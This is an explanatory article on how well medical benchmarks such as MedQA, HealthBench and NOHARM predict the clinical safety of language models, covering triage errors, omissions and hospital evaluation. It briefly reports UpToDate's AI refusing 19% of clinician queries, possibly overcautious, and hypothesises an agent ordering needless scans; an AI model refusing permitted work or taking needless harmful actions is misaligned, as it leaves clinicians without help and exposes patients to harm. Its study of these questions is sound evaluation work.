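More accurate models sometimes also give safer advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* ranked ChatGPT-5.5 first for accuracy on respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash second and Grok 4.1 third. The more accurate models also under-triaged less often, giving advice that was not urgent enough in 4, 8 and 11 of 50 high-risk cases respectively. But the accuracy scores alone do not show that the models differed mostly in under-triage and hardly at all in over-triage, where advice is more urgent than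 necessary.

### What the answer leaves out

A right answer can also lack something the patient needs. In one of Ramaswamy and colleagues' descriptions, a man who has had suicidal thoughts for weeks asks for help. ChatGPT Health scores 100% on this case because every response chose level C, which the physicians had accepted as correct. But its banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the prompt also included normal blood tests.

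NOHARM is the largest attempt to measure such omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They used language models to list the actions a doctor might take in each case, and physicians merged and checked the lists, leaving 4,249 actions. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means leaving the action out would cause harm, and a rating of 3 or less means taking it would. The harm is mild at 3 or 7, moderate at 2 or 8, and severe at 1 or 9.

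A model writes a plan in its own words, and an LLM judge matches the plan to the list of actions. The main score in the 2026 revision combines recall, the share of needed actions that the plan includes, with precision, the share of the plan's listed actions that were appropriate. Both are weighted by severity. For example, suppose the physicians rate the antibiotic for a bladder infection 9, and a urine culture and advice on when to return 8 each, and the severity weights are 24, 8 and 8. A response that only names the right antibiotic would score 100% on MedQA, but here it has a precision of 100% and a recall of 24/40 = 60%, for a combined score of 75%.

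In the first version, from December 2025, Wu and colleagues tested 31 models. The best made 12 to 15 severe errors over the 100 cases and the worst made about 40. A control that recommended only reassurance in every case made 29. The worst models made more severe errors than the control, but in fewer cases. The worst model made a severe error in 22% of cases, compared with about 29% for the control.

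In the paper that Lazarus (2026) covers in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, omissions made up 76.6% of severe errors in the first version and 50.2% of all harmful errors. The 1,100 cases were 100 real cases plus ten altered versions of each. Lazarus mistakenly gives 76.6% as the share of all harmful errors and describes all 1,100 cases as real.

Omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, partly because of the test's design. The lists include many actions that are dangerous to omit, so omissions made up 63.9% of severe errors even for a control that picked actions at random. The models' own tendency to leave things out accounts for the other 13 points or so.

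The judge also often scored an action as missing when the response implied it without stating it, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. On individual actions, though, the judge agreed with physicians (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.78). The reported harm is potential harm that would occur if a doctor followed the response as a complete plan.

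OpenEvidence's complaint about re-tests concerned NOHARM. The company's chief executive also told Lazarus that the study had not been peer-reviewed and probably would not pass review. Wu and colleagues disclose that one company said its system was being updated during the test and asked for a repeat. They report both results, so readers can compare them, though other companies did not get a second attempt. The lack of peer review is a fair reason for caution, but it does not mean the study is wrong.

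In a press release, OpenEvidence advised taking the benchmark "with a grain of salt" while promoting another result from the same study. When physicians could use any tool, they chose OpenEvidence for 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI products together for 19.8%, which is evidence that it was popular but not that it was safe.

A second benchmark, *IatroBench* (2026), supports the finding about omissions. It registered its hypotheses before testing six models, and scored harm from omissions separately from harm from bad advice. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while no model scored above 0.61 for bad advice. GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for bad advice (0.09) but scored 1.13 for omissions. The judge, Claude Opus, was also one of the six models and received the lowest omission score, so the ranking is less reliable than the overall pattern.

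### Advice to a person who can reply

A benchmark question ends when the model answers, but a patient can then add details, misunderstand the advice or ignore it. Both triage tests required a lettered answer after a single message, and the prompt instructed the model to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first.

OpenAI objected to this. A member of its health team, quoted by Kucharski, said the company had rerun the released cases and let the model respond naturally. In over 80% of the apparently concerning cases, the model asked for more context. This test is closer to how people use a chatbot, but asking is only safe if the model gives the right advice after the person replies. Someone who is struggling to breathe may also lose time answering questions.

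In the first experiment of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used their own asthma case and changed only how the models had to answer. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could use its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

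The second experiment used the 60 original descriptions and six models, and the advantage of free answers disappeared:

| Patient's message | Answer format | Right level | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | – |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |

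Free-text answers did slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. But every free-text miss was advice to see a doctor the same day, and the judges' scale had no option between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". In 60% of the free-text answers, the models also made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the person had to check or report, such as a new symptom. Whether that is good advice or a dangerous delay depends on what the person does next, and neither experiment continued the conversation.

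The evidence shows that a rate of missed emergencies from one format, based on four descriptions, is a poor estimate of what would happen to real users. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health handles emergencies safely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in their region.

Real users may get worse results than the test cases suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which people under-reported their symptoms and misapplied correct advice. In their own test, the recommended level of care changed in 13.3% of borderline cases that included reassurance from family or friends, which patients often pass on, compared with 3.3% of those without it. Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, discusses their study and a randomised trial with members of the public in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant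 Ranji, MD, SFHM*. He argues that the real test is triage in practice, where human clinicians still do better.

Clinicians do not always use good advice well either. Kucharski describes a study of almost 1,500 patient visits at primary care clinics in Kenya, where a language model reviewed clinicians' decisions. The model corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, which is all that a test of the model alone would have recorded. However, clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for changing their notes. When they acted on a suggestion, they were more likely to adopt a harmful one than a beneficial one.

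Wu and colleagues ran a randomised study with 101 physicians for the 2026 revision of NOHARM. Each physician wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI significantly improved the plans' scores. But only 72 of the physicians sent GPT-5.4 any messages, with an average of 1.8 per case, and they often left out appropriate actions that it had suggested. Adding all of its suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced higher scores than either the physicians' original plans or GPT-5.4's. These scores come from the same lists of actions as the benchmark, so the study did not measure whether better plans made patients healthier.

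### Do benchmark rankings predict clinical ones?

A benchmark that omits all this could still help in choosing a model, provided that the models with the best scores are also the best in practice. The most direct test of this is *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), from a team at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. It compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians, on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench.

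One of the journal's reviewers objected that OpenAI had created HealthBench, and that one OpenAI model graded the answers while another ranked first. The reviewer also pointed out that the general models might have trained on the questions, and that no physician had judged the answers. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the researchers responded by replacing the single grader with a panel of three models and adding a third test, which used 100 real queries that clinicians had sent to NYU's internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the responses, three to each response, without knowing which system had written them.

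*Nature Medicine* published the revised study in June 2026, with newer general models. EMARKETER reports the benchmark scores:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' average rating, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
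| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The benchmarks did predict the physicians' ratings here. HealthBench and the physicians ranked the five systems in the same order except for the top two, a rank correlation of 0.9. But the physicians' ratings differed significantly only between the general models and the other systems, not within either group, so the result is mainly evidence that HealthBench predicts which of the two groups physicians rate higher.

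Individual ratings were also unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was only 0.10 to 0.20, partly because the raters rarely used the whole rating scale and 89% to 95% of their ratings were within one point of each other. Averages over 300 ratings per system are much steadier, and all 12 physicians ranked the general models above the two clinical products. The study can support a claim about the two groups of systems, but one rating is weak evidence about an individual response.

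The physicians found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations. With 100 queries per system, the test could easily miss rare harmful responses. A system that gave no harmful responses to 100 queries could still respond harmfully in up to 3.6% of cases.

The physicians' written comments are more informative about safety, although they were optional and the researchers categorized them afterwards. Of 153 labels for problems in low-scoring responses, 55 were for incomplete clinical content, 33 for leaving out something critical to safety, and only 24 for factual errors or unsupported claims. NOHARM also found that omissions are a major problem, but these physicians identified them without working from a list of actions.

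Several objections to the comparison remain. The researchers queried the general models through a programming interface but used a web page for the clinical products, which did not offer one. The real queries came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general model, so they may suit general models better. Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* quotes the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, who expects overall ratings to favour general models because they write more fluently. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, at 2.84, which fits that explanation, but clarity also matters in a tool for busy doctors. UpToDate refused 19% of the queries, and the ratings do not show how many of those refusals were appropriate.

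OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It claimed that the researchers had a conflict of interest because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its relevant interests. A later study found that OpenEvidence did better than the general models, but OpenEvidence helped collect the data and paid the physicians who rated the answers.

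NOHARM's 2026 revision gives a different ranking from the NYU study, with clinical products that search medical sources outperforming general models. The two studies tested different sets of products, and NOHARM puts more weight on complete plans. In NOHARM's first version, MedQA scores had no significant correlation with the models' safety or completeness, only with their tendency to avoid actions of doubtful value (a correlation of 0.51). The best predictor of safety was LMArena, a general ranking based on users' preferences, with a correlation of 0.64, which accounts for 41% of the variation in safety between models.

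### What benchmarks are still good for

These results are a reason to add other tests while keeping the benchmarks. A program can score all 1,273 MedQA questions in minutes, and anyone can repeat the test. The NYU team needed 1,800 physician assessments for 100 queries and six systems, and each new model would need another 300. Their study took more than six months to go from submission to publication, and in that time the team replaced all three general models with newer versions.

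A low score is informative even when a high one is not, because a model that can't choose a safe antibiotic for a pregnant woman from a list is unlikely to do better in a real consultation. Benchmarks can also track real progress when the gaps are large, like the one between the two groups in the NYU study.

NOHARM is a useful compromise because physicians rate the possible actions once, and a program can then score any number of models. It also keeps 70% of its cases private. To check that the split between public and private cases would expose memorisation, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on the public cases. That model scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones, a pattern none of the tested models showed.

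### What to ask for beyond a score

A hospital considering a model should first test it on the hospital's own cases. It can take several hundred recent questions from its clinicians, remove identifying details, and have physicians rate the responses without knowing which product wrote them. The sample should include questions that lack necessary information, so the hospital can measure how often the model declines to answer when it should and when it shouldn't. If the model states its confidence, the hospital can compare the stated confidence with the model's accuracy.

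The results should list errors by their consequences and report missed emergencies as a share of all emergencies. Estimating that share precisely requires adding extra emergencies to the sample. If a model misses 10% of emergencies, a random sample of 1,000 messages containing 50 emergencies would show about five misses, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 22%. With 300 emergencies, the interval narrows to 7% to 14%. Physicians should also write down the actions each case requires before they see any responses, because omissions are easy to overlook in a fluent answer.

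Medical agents, which carry out a series of steps such as searching records and ordering tests, need further checks. *How to benchmark medical AI agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Kather and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing an agent's clinical reasoning, the safety of its process and its use of resources as well as its final output. An agent that orders a scan for every patient with a headache may reach the right diagnosis each time, but it exposes many people to needless radiation and delays scans for others. A hospital should therefore ask for complete logs of the agent's actions, including any it started and then reversed.

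The next step is a trial with the people who will use the model. The hospital can randomly assign clinicians or clinics to work with or without it, then compare their final decisions, how often they accept bad advice and how often they ignore good advice. For a patient-facing chatbot, the trial should record what patients do after the conversation. Where possible, it should also measure outcomes such as complications and unplanned admissions. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is not yet enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patient outcomes, so a developer who makes that claim should be able to support it with trial results.

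A result applies only to the version the hospital tested. The contract should require the developer to notify the hospital of each update, so that the hospital can rerun its own cases before clinicians use the new version.
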